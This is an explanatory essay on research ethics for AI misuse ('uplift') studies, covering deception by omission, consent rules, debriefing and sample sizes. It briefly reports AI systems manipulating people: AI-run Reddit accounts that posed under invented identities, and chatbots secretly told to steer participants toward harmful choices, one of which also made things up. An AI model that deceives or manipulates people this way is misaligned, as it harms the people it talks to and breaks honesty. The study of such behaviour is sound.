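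## Is leaving out the purpose deception if nothing false is said?

A research team can withhold a misuse study's purpose without lying. In the invented laboratory, the consent form could say only that "we are studying how people use AI in laboratory work", which is true. Whether this deceives the volunteers depends on how deception is defined. Some researchers hold that only false statements deceive. A broader definition covers every deliberate attempt to make someone believe something false, with or without words. One can also set the definition aside and ask what participants could reasonably have expected to be told.

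### Only false statements deceive

Most experimental economists define deception as telling participants something false, and their journals generally refuse studies that do so. The economist Hey wrote in 1998 that there is "a world of difference" between not telling participants things and telling them the wrong things. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, found much the same distinction in psychology when they collected 15 reviews that had counted how often published experiments used deception. The reviewers agreed that intentional false statements were deception, and Adair and colleagues expressly didn't count a simple failure to disclose the true purpose. Even Baumrind, a strict critic of deception, accepted that incomplete disclosure is not intentional deception.

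The best argument for counting only false statements as deception is that researchers can't tell participants everything they know about their hypotheses, the other conditions and earlier results. If every omission were deception, every experiment would be deceptive, and the term would no longer distinguish the practices worth banning. False statements are also comparatively easy to identify, because an ethics board can check each sentence of a consent form against the facts without guessing at anyone's motives.

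The distinction between omitting and lying also protects what experimenters need most, participants' trust in the instructions. Wilson (2014) writes in *The meaning of deceive in experimental economic science* that economists avoid deception to preserve their reputation with participants, not because they object to dishonesty as such. They want people to respond to the money on offer, not to suspected tricks. Participants who know that researchers leave things out but never lie can still rely on what researchers tell them.

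But researchers can mislead people without breaking this rule. The invented laboratory could leave course brochures on the benches instead of telling novices that it is testing materials for a college course. The novices would reach the same false conclusion, even though nobody had said anything false.

### Deliberately causing a false belief

The brochures are deceptive if deceiving means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief in any way, including by omission. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan took this view in 1977, and some psychologists use the word similarly. The Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* gives two examples of deception in experiments. One is telling participants that they will interact with other participants when their partners are actors or computer programs. The other is omitting details to avoid influencing participants' expectations.

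This definition fits what seems to be wrong with lying. A liar gives someone a false belief in order to influence what she does. Someone who uses a brochure to give her the same belief influences her just as much, and she has just as much reason to complain when she finds out.

Under this definition, leaving something out isn't always deceptive, because having no belief about something is different from having a false one. Suppose the invented laboratory leaves out the danger only so that novices won't censor their questions. That plan works equally well whether a novice has no opinion about the purpose or wrongly thinks the study is about training. The researchers may have foreseen that she would form a false belief, but their plan didn't depend on it. Now suppose the researchers chose the same wording because people relax when they think they are helping to improve training. That plan works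 only if the novices believe something false, so the researchers are deceiving them.

The same consent form could therefore be deceptive in one laboratory and not in another, depending on the researchers' motive for leaving out the purpose. That is reasonable in philosophy but awkward for an ethics board, which can't determine the motive from the form. Researchers also have an interest in describing their own motives favorably.

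Staff can also deceive by omission after the study starts. For example, a novice might tell a staff member how glad she is to be helping to train future students. He knows she is mistaken but says nothing, because correcting her would spoil the study. If he stays silent so that she will keep believing it, he is deceiving her under the broad definition, but under the narrow one he would deceive her only if he agreed with her. He could avoid deceiving her under either definition by saying that he can't discuss the purpose until the end.

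### What a true sentence implies

People often take more from a sentence than its words state. If a colleague reports that some of the cell cultures survived, her listeners will conclude that others died, although the sentence would still be true if all of them had survived. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature. Listeners draw it because they assume the speaker is cooperating and giving as much relevant information as the situation calls for.

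A novice reads consent forms in the same way. Under the heading "Purpose of the study", she sees that "we are studying how people use AI in laboratory work". She assumes that the researchers have stated their purpose there and would have mentioned something as striking as biological weapons, so she concludes that biological weapons are not part of it. She has drawn a false conclusion from true statements, and the researchers could easily have predicted that she would.

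A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself, as in "Some of the cultures survived, in fact all of them." Researchers can do this by adding, "This is part of our purpose, and we will explain the rest on the last day", as they would under authorised concealment. The novice still doesn't know about the danger, but she no longer has reason to think she knows the whole purpose. Writing "one of our aims" would also help, though a hurried reader could miss the hint.

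A consent form that doesn't mention the purpose implies less than one that gives only part of it, because participants have no partial answer to mistake for a complete one. It still implies that the research isn't about weapons, since most people would expect to be warned if it were.

Someone who thinks only false statements deceive can reply that the novice drew the conclusion herself, and that adults know consent forms are vague. This reply has some force if the researchers chose a general description for brevity, but much less if they chose it because they expected her to draw that conclusion.

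### What participants could reasonably expect to be told

An omission may wrong participants whether or not it counts as deception. Athanassoulis and Wilson argued in 2009 that withholding information is wrong when participants could reasonably expect to be told it.

Hertwig and Ortmann come close to this idea when they discuss participants' "default assumptions". People who arrive at a laboratory usually assume, for example, that the experiment won't begin until someone says so. If a friendly conversation at the door is already part of it, nobody has lied, but many participants would feel tricked. Hertwig and Ortmann report no agreement on whether such cases count as deception, and some reviewers who counted deceptive experiments included them while others didn't.

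An uplift study might withhold its hypothesis or its connection with biological weapons, and volunteers have different expectations about each. They don't normally expect to hear which arm the researchers think will do better, and knowing it would rarely change their minds about joining. But they do expect to hear about anything that would matter to that decision, and for some people a connection with biological weapons would matter a great deal, even if the cells are harmless and the research is meant to prevent attacks. They may object to such research on principle or not want it on their record.

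The view must be about what participants are entitled to expect, rather than what they predict, and somebody has to decide what that is. If a reasonable expectation were only a prediction, participants who predicted deception would have no grounds for complaint when it happened, and researchers could make lying acceptable by lying often enough. Participants may suspect deception even where it is banned. In a 2020 survey of students on the participant lists of three economics laboratories that banned deception, only 21% answered "never" when asked how often they thought their laboratory used it.

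Hertwig and Ortmann suggest that researchers explain everything after the study and count it as deceptive if participants felt misled. Hertwig and Ortmann knew of nobody who had tried this. It would replace guesses about participants' reactions with evidence, but a study that lied could count as honest if its participants were forgiving, and they would judge it only after taking part, too late to protect them. A team could partly solve the second problem by asking a small pilot group before the main study.

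### Where the verdicts split

All three views agree that telling participants the full purpose does not deceive them about it, and that giving a false purpose is deceptive. They disagree about true but partial descriptions, which are the ones researchers are most likely to want.

| What participants hear | Is anything false? | Do the researchers intend a false belief? | Would it defeat reasonable expectations? |
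|---|---|---|---|
| The full purpose | No | No | No |
| An imagined weapons group, openly fictional | No | Usually not, since the danger is plain | Probably not, if they also learn how the results will be used |
| A preparedness exercise for an agency that really wants the results | No | Yes, if participants are meant to think that protection is all they are helping with | Possibly |
| Work that the laboratory really needs | No | Probably, because it supplies a different reason for the task | Probably |
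| "We are studying how people use AI in laboratory work" | No | Depends on why the researchers chose the wording | Probably, for people who would object to the full purpose |
| No purpose at all | No | Usually not | Probably, for the same people |
| A college course that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The preparedness exercise is a borderline case of deception because the omitted purpose overlaps with the stated one. A participant who learns the full purpose at the end may feel that she was first told a softened version of the truth.

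The fictional scenario already reveals the danger, but participants may still wonder what the exercise is for. If the researchers let them think they are testing a training game, the fiction hides the study's actual purpose, which is to assess the risk of AI misuse.

The views differ most over describing the study as research assistance. Every sentence in the description can be accurate, but a participant who believes the study is about the cells may not realise that the researchers are studying her. She would be wrong about what kind of activity she had joined, which is a larger mistake than not knowing the hypothesis. Adding "we will also be measuring how well people do with and without AI" would correct that mistake without mentioning the misuse risk.

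In a 2026 AI experiment, Tabach gave his writers a true but general description of the study, which he called a "cover story", that left out his interest in the warning about AI detection. This was not deceptive on the narrow definition. It probably wasn't on the broad one either, because he needed the writers not to know his hypothesis and gained nothing if they believed something false. The writers also seem to have had little to object to, since few people would refuse to write about remote work because a researcher was interested in detection warnings. People are more likely to object to a purpose that involves weapons.

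Tabach treated the people who judged the writing less openly. He showed them two texts at a time and asked which one "was written by a human", without telling them that both writers had had a chatbot. A question can't be true or false, so someone applying the narrow definition strictly might acquit him. But this question makes sense only if one text is human and the other isn't, and Tabach himself describes the judges' task as intentionally deceptive. (At least one writer never used the chatbot, so for some pairs the question happened to have a right answer.)

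In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) told participants something false. He asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. After four of each person's 20 comparisons, the next page showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one." In 91% of these cases the participant didn't report the switch, and some participants gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

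Wu described the task as "AI response evaluation", about as general as Tabach's description. Both therefore withheld their hypotheses, but only Wu also made a false statement, and he calls the switch deception in his ethics statement. Afterwards he explained the switch to all participants and let them withdraw their data, but nobody did. In the 9% of cases where participants caught the switch, they did not believe the false statement, so on the broad definition Wu had only tried to deceive them.

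### What researchers and participants call deceptive

Krawczyk (2019), in *What should be regarded as deception in experimental economics?*, surveyed 143 researchers, from graduate students to professors, and about 400 undergraduate participants at the University of Warsaw. Opinions varied widely within each group, but the two groups ranked the practices in a rather similar order, and participants were more tolerant of deception than researchers. Respondents generally thought false statements were worse than omissions. They also judged a practice more harshly if it affected how participants behaved in the experiment or whether they would come back.

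Two larger surveys suggest that people consider more than whether the words are true when they judge whether a practice is deceptive. In 2018, 756 experimental economists from around the world answered questions about deception, and most rated seven practices from 1 (not deceptive at all) to 7 (extremely deceptive). In 2020, 445 students on the participant lists of two American universities and one British university rated the same practices. Neither group received a definition of deception.

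| Practice | Researchers' average | Students' average |
|---|---|---|
| Using people's answers in a way they were not told about | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Announcing random new partners each round, but drawing them only from a subgroup | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Not telling people that they are in an experiment | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Reporting the average of "a sample" of participants without saying that it is unrepresentative | 3.8 | 3.9 |
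| Announcing ten rounds, then adding ten more | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Relying on people to misread the instructions | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Not revealing that actors or scripted computers are taking part | 5.3 | 4.2 |

The researchers' ratings suggest that participants can be deceived without being told anything false. The researchers gave the highest score to not revealing actors or computers, although the version they read mentioned no false statement. They gave one of the lowest scores to the inaccurate announcement about random partners. How badly participants misunderstand their situation seems to matter more than whether a statement is false. Someone who believes a computer opponent is human misunderstands the whole game, while someone who doesn't know that their partners come from a smaller group is wrong only about a detail.

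Of the practices in the survey, relying on misreading is the closest to implicature. The survey's example was an experimenter who calls a draw "random" when the chances are 75% and 25%, knowing that people will assume they are equal. Researchers rated the practice at 4.8, much closer to hidden actors than to ordinary omissions, even though such a draw is arguably still random. That rating should worry a team that chooses a true sentence because participants will draw a false conclusion from it.

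None of the seven practices was withholding a study's purpose. The closest was using people's answers in an undisclosed way, which both groups rated fairly low. Researchers rated its appropriateness 5.2 out of 7, and students 5.0, if the question mattered and there was no other good way to answer it. But the examples they read were mild, such as showing one participant's predictions to others. Someone who accepts that may still object if she learns that her laboratory work was used in an assessment of biological weapons.

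The students also disagreed with the researchers about not telling people that they are in an experiment, which the students rated the most deceptive practice. Researchers who rely on their own sense of what is harmless could therefore misjudge which omissions participants will mind.

### Does omission damage trust in later studies?

Economists often defend their ban on deception by comparing trust to a shared resource, which Hertwig and Ortmann liken to clean water. A researcher who lies gets a convenient experiment but harms other researchers, whose participants stop believing instructions. An omission could do similar harm. A volunteer who learns on the last day that her cell culture was part of a study of biological weapons may suspect that the next consent form she reads also leaves something out.

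But she would have learned that researchers' statements may be incomplete, whereas a volunteer who had been lied to would have learned that they may be false. Laboratory participants depend on being told that their materials are harmless and who will see their chat logs. They can still believe those assurances if they suspect researchers only of omissions, but not if they suspect them of lying. This is a good reason to expect omission to do less damage than lying, provided that participants draw the distinction.

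The most direct test of the damage is Jamison, Karlan and Schechter's *To deceive or not to deceive* (2008). They invited 261 people to play a game for money at a laboratory in Berkeley. One player could send money to a partner, who received triple the amount and decided how much to return. In half of the sessions people played with each other, and in the other half they played against a computer that they believed was a person, then learned the truth while they waited to be paid. A few weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone back for what looked like an unrelated experiment.

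| | Not deceived | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Returned, everyone | 58% | 51% |
| Returned, women | 66% | 43% |
| Returned, men | 48% | 65% |
| Made inconsistent choices between gambles on returning | 2.6% | 13.8% |

The overall difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect of deception could be anything from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about five. The fall among women was the only difference in return rates that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Jamison and colleagues made. Deceived people were also less likely to return if they had been unlucky with their pay, perhaps because they suspected that the researchers had rigged the pay too.

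The deceived participants who came back mostly behaved like the others. They kept similar amounts when dividing money with a stranger, and cooperated about as often in a game where betrayal paid better. But in a series of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, more of them switched back and forth inconsistently. Jamison and colleagues suggest that they may have stopped taking the research seriously. That would be a problem for an uplift study, which depends on sustained effort, but the result rests on about nine people in the deceived group and two in the other. Only 55% of the original participants returned, so the difference could reflect who came back rather than how deception changed them.

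We can learn little about omission from the experiment, because the deceived group heard a false statement about their partners. To separate the effects of omission from those of false statements, researchers would need another group who were given a true description and later learned that it had left out something important. Jamison and colleagues did withhold from all participants that the second experiment continued the first. When participants found out, they all agreed to let the researchers use their data, but they were still waiting for their money, and nobody measured whether they came back again.

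Other evidence on lying is mixed. Barrera and Simpson found in 2012 that deceiving people changed what they believed about researchers but not how they behaved in later experiments. In the 2020 student survey, 25% said they would take part less often if they knew their laboratory had deceived them. Hertwig and Ortmann cite older studies in which people who had experienced deception cared less about following instructions, and two from the 1990s in which such people expected more deception in future. They also found that in ten of 14 conformity studies, participants who suspected a trick during the experiment went along with the group less than those who didn't.

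Participants can also be suspicious of teams that have never lied. Hertwig and Ortmann observe that such teams may be the most vulnerable to this suspicion, because they are less likely to ask participants whether they suspect anything. A volunteer who has taken part in several psychology experiments may arrive at an uplift study looking for deception, even if its consent form states the full purpose.

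The damage an omission could do probably depends on who takes part. Novices recruited from the public for a single trial may never join another. The experts who test AI systems for dangerous abilities are a smaller group, and the same people may work on several studies. If they learned that one team had hidden a weapons purpose behind a general description, they would have good reason to ask the next team what its description left out.

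## What do research ethics rules allow, and what must participants be told?

Research ethics rules generally let a team withhold part of a study's purpose if the risk to participants is low, the study would not work otherwise, and the team tells participants afterwards what it withheld. Several also forbid withholding anything that would affect a person's decision to join. Some people would refuse to join a study connected with biological weapons, so a team that withheld this connection could meet all three conditions and still break the rules.

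### Which rules bind an AI company?

Most American rules on research with people are based on the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report allows incomplete disclosure only if it is truly necessary for the goals of the research, no undisclosed risk is more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing participants, when appropriate, and for sending them the results. It also says that researchers should always answer direct questions truthfully and never hide a risk to win people's cooperation. They should distinguish disclosures that would invalidate the study from those that would only inconvenience the researchers.

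The Belmont Report states principles, but the binding American rules are in the Common Rule, a federal regulation published in the government's online code, the eCFR, as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). It covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and most such research needs approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board or IRB. An AI company that funds its own study and runs it with its own staff is usually outside the rule, though taking federal money can bring it under the rule. A university partner may insist on the same standards regardless of who funds the study. State and foreign laws may impose further duties.

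The Common Rule also doesn't count "authorized operational activities" in support of national security as research, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify. An agency that measured uplift only to plan its own defences might claim this exclusion. The claim would be weaker if the agency designed the study to produce generalizable knowledge, because the regulation defines research by that purpose.

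Professional codes apply to individual researchers rather than to a project as a whole. A psychologist who belongs to the American Psychological Association (APA) must follow its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) even if she works for a company whose other staff have no such code.

| Rules | When they bind a privately funded AI company | Main conditions for withholding or misstating the purpose |
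|---|---|---|
| Belmont Report | Not by itself, though ethics boards rely on it | Necessity, no hidden risk above minimal, a plan for debriefing |
| Common Rule | When a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates the study | Minimal risk, impracticable otherwise, no harm to participants' rights or welfare |
| APA code | Through any member on the team | For deception: significant value, no feasible alternative, nothing false about pain or severe distress |
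| Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2) | Through a partner institution that Canada's federal research agencies fund | Minimal risk, impracticable otherwise, debriefing where possible |
| British Psychological Society code | Through any member on the team | Strong scientific merit, no other way to get the result, a plan for dealing with harm |

The British code distinguishes withholding details of a hypothesis from giving participants a false purpose, and treats a false purpose as especially serious when it sounds more harmless than the real one. An example would be telling participants in a study of biological weapons risk that the study is about a college course.

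### What a consent form may omit

Under the Common Rule, a consent form must explain the purposes of the research. An IRB can approve a form without that explanation if it finds that the research involves no more than minimal risk, that the team could not practicably carry it out otherwise, and that the omission will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare. Whenever appropriate, the team must also give participants more information afterwards. (A further condition concerns identifiable data.)

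When the board shortens the form, it may drop items from the list of required contents, including the study's purpose, but not the general requirements that govern the whole procedure. One requires that people receive the information "that a reasonable person would want to have" to decide whether to participate. Another requires the form to begin with the key information about why someone might or might not want to take part. Both requirements cover a person's reasons as well as her risks, so a fact can be essential even if it could never harm her.

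An IRB could therefore let the hypothetical laboratory omit its statement of purpose, but the laboratory would still have to mention the connection with biological weapons if a reasonable person would want to know about it. The regulation does not define a reasonable person, so two boards could decide the same case differently. One board might allow the omission because growing harmless cells does not commit participants to anything, while another might decide by considering how its own members would feel if they learned the purpose on the last day of the study.

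A board can also waive informed consent entirely on the same conditions, which also removes the reasonable-person requirement. This makes sense for research on old records whose subjects cannot be traced. A laboratory that sees its volunteers several times a week could hardly claim that asking for their consent was impracticable.

Other rules protect the decision to join more directly. Under the University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024), researchers should not deceive participants about any aspect of a study that would affect their willingness to take part. The research section of the APA code, reprinted in Texas State University's textbook *Research Ethics*, requires psychologists to tell participants the study's purpose and any foreseeable factors that might influence their willingness, such as risks or discomfort. An older set of APA principles, preserved in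 Fresno State's *The Ethical Principles*, went further and required researchers to disclose everything that might reasonably influence willingness and to explain anything else participants asked about.

The Belmont Report's duty to answer participants' questions has no exception for questions that researchers would rather avoid, which creates a problem for a team that conceals its purpose. If a novice asks, "Is this about weapons?", a staff member who says no is lying. If he says that he can't discuss the purpose yet, he is being truthful but not really answering, and she will probably draw her own conclusion. A team that takes this duty seriously has to prepare an honest answer before the study begins and accept that some volunteers will learn more about its purpose than others.

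### Would an uplift study meet the conditions?

The Common Rule defines minimal risk as likely harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. Measuring small volumes and tending harmless cells should easily meet that standard for physical injury. But the Belmont Report also counts legal, social and economic harm. The invented laboratory records what each volunteer asks the chatbot. If those records leaked after the study's purpose became public, a volunteer's name would appear in a file on biological weapons, beside questions she had thought were about routine cell care.

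This is unlikely to happen, and a sensible official would see that the questions were harmless. The definition of minimal risk covers both the probability and the magnitude of harm, so a board could reasonably find the risk minimal if the laboratory stores the logs securely and apart from participants' names. An openly hazardous written study is a harder case, because its logs would contain material that might worry an investigator. Brown University does not accept concealment that hides legal, financial or social risks, or that leads people to take part who would otherwise have declined.

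IRBs protect the volunteers in a study and have little to do with risks to the public. In weighing risks, a board should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that the research produces. Somebody else has to judge whether the results are safe to publish and whether the training could make a volunteer dangerous. IRB approval is therefore not proof that a company's trial was safe for the public.

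It is difficult to show that withholding a study's purpose is necessary. OpenAI told participants about the danger and still ran its study, so disclosure does not make uplift research impossible, at least when the tasks are written. In laboratory studies, a team that only suspects disclosure would bias participants has not shown that it would invalidate the result. The team may have a better case if it has piloted a consent form that states the full purpose and seen participants stop asking questions.

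Even then, the laboratory's reason for concealing the purpose may also be a good reason to disclose it. The laboratory may fear that informed volunteers will avoid useful questions because a record is kept, or stop trying because they disapprove. People who would do either might well have refused to join, so the laboratory would be withholding information they needed when deciding whether to take part. This problem mostly goes away if the laboratory fears only that volunteers will try to confirm its hypothesis, because few people would refuse to join over a hypothesis. However, survey experiments have found the least evidence for that bias.

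The purpose is one of several facts that a volunteer might want, and the laboratory can disclose some of the others without revealing it.

| Fact | Why a volunteer might care | Could the form include it and still conceal the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff log her searches and chats | Someone might later read innocent questions as sinister | Yes |
| Taking part could raise questions in a visa application or security clearance | She may have to explain the study to an official before she knows what it is for | Partly, by stating that it has a security aspect |
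| The techniques have dangerous as well as peaceful uses | She may not want the skill, or any suspicion that comes with it | Partly, since this is true of much laboratory training |
| The results will help to assess the risk of biological weapons | She may object to such work on principle | No |

A laboratory that conceals a study's purpose must still tell participants that their chats are logged. A board can waive the signature on a consent form if the form would be the only record linking a volunteer to the study and a breach of confidentiality would be the main risk. The volunteer then chooses whether to sign. This waiver would rarely apply here, because the payroll and chat logs also identify volunteers.

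The objection on principle is the hardest to address. The Belmont Report suggests judging disclosure by what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, because someone who takes on risks without needing to may want to know considerably more than a patient would. A volunteer in an uplift study also doesn't need the study and contributes her effort to it, so it seems fair to give some weight to what she would refuse to help with.

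Researchers can estimate how many people would refuse if they knew a study's purpose. J-PAL's *Ethical conduct of randomized evaluations*, guidance from a network of economists who run field trials, advises researchers to ask members of the communities they work in whether they are comfortable with the plans. An uplift team could describe the whole study to people who resemble its intended volunteers but won't take part. Withholding the purpose looks minor if one in 50 would decline, mostly out of dislike for laboratories. But if one in five would decline because of the study's connection to weapons, the team would be enrolling many people against their probable wishes.

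### Agreeing not to know

Wendler's *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* begins with the conflict that all of these rules try to manage. Everyone agrees that researchers must respect people's autonomy and inform them honestly, but honest information can make some research impossible. In 2004 Wendler and Miller proposed a way around this called authorised deception, in which researchers warn people that the study will mislead them, so anyone who dislikes the idea can decline to take part. Authorised concealment applies the same approach to withholding information. The Belmont Report had already described its milder form, in which researchers tell participants that they will not reveal some features of the research until it ends.

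Researchers can state briefly in the consent form that it is incomplete, without hinting at what has been left out. A sample in the University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* opens with "For scientific reasons, this consent form does not include complete information".

The Common Rule exempts from full review certain "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, which must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, unlikely to have lasting bad effects, and not something participants would find offensive or embarrassing. If the researchers deceive people about the purpose, the exemption applies only when each participant has agreed beforehand to be "unaware of or misled regarding the nature or purposes of the research". *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from SACHRP, the federal committee that advises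 on these rules, explains that full review would add little in such cases because the risk is low and asking people to agree beforehand respects their autonomy.

Universities disagree about whether the agreement requirement covers simple omission. The University of Maine's guidance requires agreement only for deception, while William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* also requires it for incomplete disclosure. The regulation gives some support to each reading, because its condition applies to research that "involves deceiving the subjects", but the agreement it requires mentions people who will be merely unaware. An eight-week trial would not qualify for the exemption under either reading, because it isn't brief and its data would include a living cell culture, whereas the exemption covers only spoken or written answers and recordings. An afternoon of inoffensive written questions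 might qualify, and its designers would be wise to follow the stricter reading, since that takes only one extra sentence.

Some researchers object to telling participants that information is being withheld. When some members of the University of Utah's ethics board suggested a standard warning that participants were not hearing everything, Rhodewalt and other researchers there replied that it could bias them. Rhodewalt said in Relias Media's *Deceiving subjects* that they would be inviting only "the kind of person who didn't mind being deceived". The worry is that the warning could both change who enrols and make those who do enrol suspicious.

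The available results on suspicion are reassuring. Wiener and Erker found in 1986 that warning people of possible misinformation did not change how they judged responsibility, and Martin and Katz found in 2010 that authorised deception did not change the size of the placebo effect on pain produced in a laboratory. These results agree with the older forewarning experiments. But judging a described case or feeling pain takes minutes and gives people little reason to investigate. A novice in a laboratory study who knows that something is being hidden from her has weeks to work out what it is, with cell cultures and blocked chatbots as clues.

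Authorised concealment also protects conscientious objectors less than it appears to. A volunteer who agrees not to know part of a study's purpose probably expects a psychological trick, such as a hidden test of patience, and has not agreed to help with research on weapons. A team could give objectors more protection by showing every applicant a list of subjects, such as animal experiments, military research, commercial products and the prevention of weapons misuse, and asking which they would refuse to assist. It would then enrol only people who had not refused any subject that applied to the study. The weapons entry would hint at the study's purpose, but it would be one of several entries, and objectors would have a real chance to stay out.

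### Two experiments in AI persuasion

Two studies of whether AI can influence people differ sharply in what people knew when they took part. In the first, University of Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to argue with users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers did not ask the users for consent, and some of the accounts used invented identities, including that of a rape survivor. The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025, after it ended.

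In the second, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary dilemmas with a chatbot, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each participant rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after the conversation. Some had a neutral chatbot. Others had one with a secret instruction to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third group had a chatbot with the same instruction and a list of manipulation tactics. With the manipulative chatbots, participants moved to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions. (For the neutral one, the abstract gives 35.8% and the results section 28.3%. The gap is large either way.)

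The University of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved Sabour and colleagues' study, which they described to participants as research on personalised AI-assisted decision-making. This was true but left out the manipulation. The concealment went beyond the description, because the chatbot given manipulation tactics also made things up in 3.9% of its replies about purchases. To limit the harm, the researchers screened out people with physical or mental illnesses and used fictional scenarios. As soon as participants finished, the researchers explained the true aims, identified the best option in each scenario and said why the others might be harmful.

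The Reddit users had no such protection. They didn't know they were in an experiment, so they could not decline or leave. Someone who had confided in an invented survivor could learn the truth later, but by then it was too late to refuse the conversation. The participants in the Hong Kong study had chosen to join an experiment and talk to an AI, and had misunderstood only what the AI was trying to do.

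Unlike in an uplift study, learning the truth also made participants in that study safer, because someone who has learned how a chatbot manipulated her may notice it next time.

### When the explanation is a hazard

In the invented laboratory, a novice learns to keep cells alive. If staff tell her on the last day that this skill is a step towards a biological weapon, they respect her right to know what she took part in, but they also point out a connection she might never have made. Most of a few hundred volunteers will never think of it again, so the total added danger is small, but it is not obviously zero.

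The risk of telling participants the study's purpose depends mainly on how much detail the staff give. It is common knowledge that weapons work requires laboratory skills, and the published paper will probably mention it anyway. A participant with bad intentions would learn more from hearing which step in weapons work each task represented, where the chatbot helped most, and how close she had come to succeeding.

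Ordinary debriefing rules weren't written with this problem in mind. *SOP #14 Deception in Research w/ Sample Debriefing Scripts*, from the College of St. Scholastica, requires researchers to explain the true goals, undo the effects of any false information, say why deception was necessary and let participants withdraw their data. The APA code, as Texas State University reprints it, gives psychologists more leeway. They may postpone or withhold information about a study if scientific or humane values justify it and they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. But if they have deceived participants, they must explain the deception by the end of data collection at the latest. A team that expects to have trouble explaining its study's purpose therefore has one more reason to avoid a cover story.

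If a full debriefing could itself be hazardous, a team could delay it, make it partial or keep it general. In a delayed debriefing, every participant gets the full account, but only after the last one has finished. This keeps early participants from telling later ones the study's purpose, which is useful when groups start months apart. It does not reduce the hazard, because all participants eventually learn the same thing. Some will also have moved away or read about the study in the news before they are debriefed.

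In a partial debriefing, staff tell participants that the study assessed misuse risk but leave out the technical detail. They might tell a novice that her own tasks were harmless and that they will not discuss how particular tasks relate to the danger. She then knows the study's purpose and what kind of information staff have withheld.

In a general debriefing, researchers would tell volunteers only that the results will help make AI safer. This reveals the least, but a volunteer who objects to weapons research would not learn that she had contributed to some, and so could not ask to have her data withdrawn. For harmless tasks, the partial debriefing seems clearly better because it gives volunteers the fact most likely to matter to them and withholds the ones most useful to a wrongdoer.

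The right to withdraw data is a smaller problem for the analysis. Suppose each arm of the invented study has 100 people, and ten of the 40 who succeeded with AI withdraw their results because they dislike what the results imply. The success rate in that arm falls to 30 out of 90, or about 33%, and the uplift ratio drops from 2 to about 1.7. Everyone in Wu's experiment and in Jamison and colleagues' let the researchers keep their data, but neither experiment involved weapons. A team can at least report how many people in each arm withdrew their data.

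The conflict is worst for tasks that teach something truly hazardous. Participants can usually tell what such tasks are about, so the team can warn them before the work starts, as OpenAI did. A team should not disguise a task that is too dangerous to explain afterwards.

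## How could a study find out whether its framing mattered?

The most direct way is to tell different participants different things. In a two-by-two design, the invented laboratory would randomly decide whether each novice gets the chatbot and, separately, whether she learns that the study measures misuse risk. Comparing the groups could help show whether disclosure has the effect described earlier, in which participants avoid questions that might look bad in a chat log.

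| | AI arm | Internet-only arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose concealed | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Purpose disclosed | 24% | 16% | 8 points |

The interaction, *I*, is the uplift under concealment minus the uplift under disclosure, here 20 − 8 = 12 percentage points. If it were zero, the framing would not have changed the measured difference between the arms, but it might still have lowered success in both.

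Statisticians call this a factorial design, and some have disliked it because each of the four groups is small. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes the statistician Yates's reply that only a factorial experiment can assess an interaction. The laboratory should still report the uplift separately for each framing, because the pooled average of 14 points would be wrong for both.

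The laboratory also has to decide when to reveal the purpose. If half of the consent forms state it, some people will decline because of it, and the interaction will reflect changes in who takes part as well as changes in behaviour. To measure behaviour alone, the laboratory could use authorised concealment, in which everyone agrees beforehand that staff will tell some participants more than others. Staff would make the random assignments after participants had signed.

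### What the interaction costs

If a group has *n* members and a true success rate *p*, its measured success rate has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When researchers subtract one group's rate from another's, the variances add up. The number of people needed in each group is therefore

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *S* / *d*²

Here *d* is the effect to detect and *S* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the groups in the comparison. The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

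| | Uplift, purpose concealed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2 | 4 |
| *S* | 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 | 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.1824 + 0.1344 = 0.7168 |
| *d* | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| People per group | about 78.5 | about 391 |
| People in all | about 157 | about 1,560 |

Detecting the interaction takes ten times as many people as detecting the uplift because the interaction is smaller, its estimate carries the random error of four groups instead of two, and the study has twice as many groups to fill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a rule of thumb that an interaction needs about four times the sample of a main effect, but that holds only when the two effects are the same size. The guidelines also recommend a 0.5% significance threshold for new claims about AI, which would raise the total to about 2,650.

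This is impractical for a long laboratory trial. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. At that rate, 1,560 people would need about 230,000 hours of supervised bench time. Among the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, the median sample was 110, and only three had more than 1,000 participants.

Participants who share a laboratory for eight weeks also talk to each other. If half of those not told the study's purpose learned it from the informed group and reacted the same way, the interaction would shrink to six points, and detecting it would take about 5,900 people. The laboratory could run the two framings at separate sites or in separate months, but then a difference between the sites or months could be mistaken for an effect of framing.

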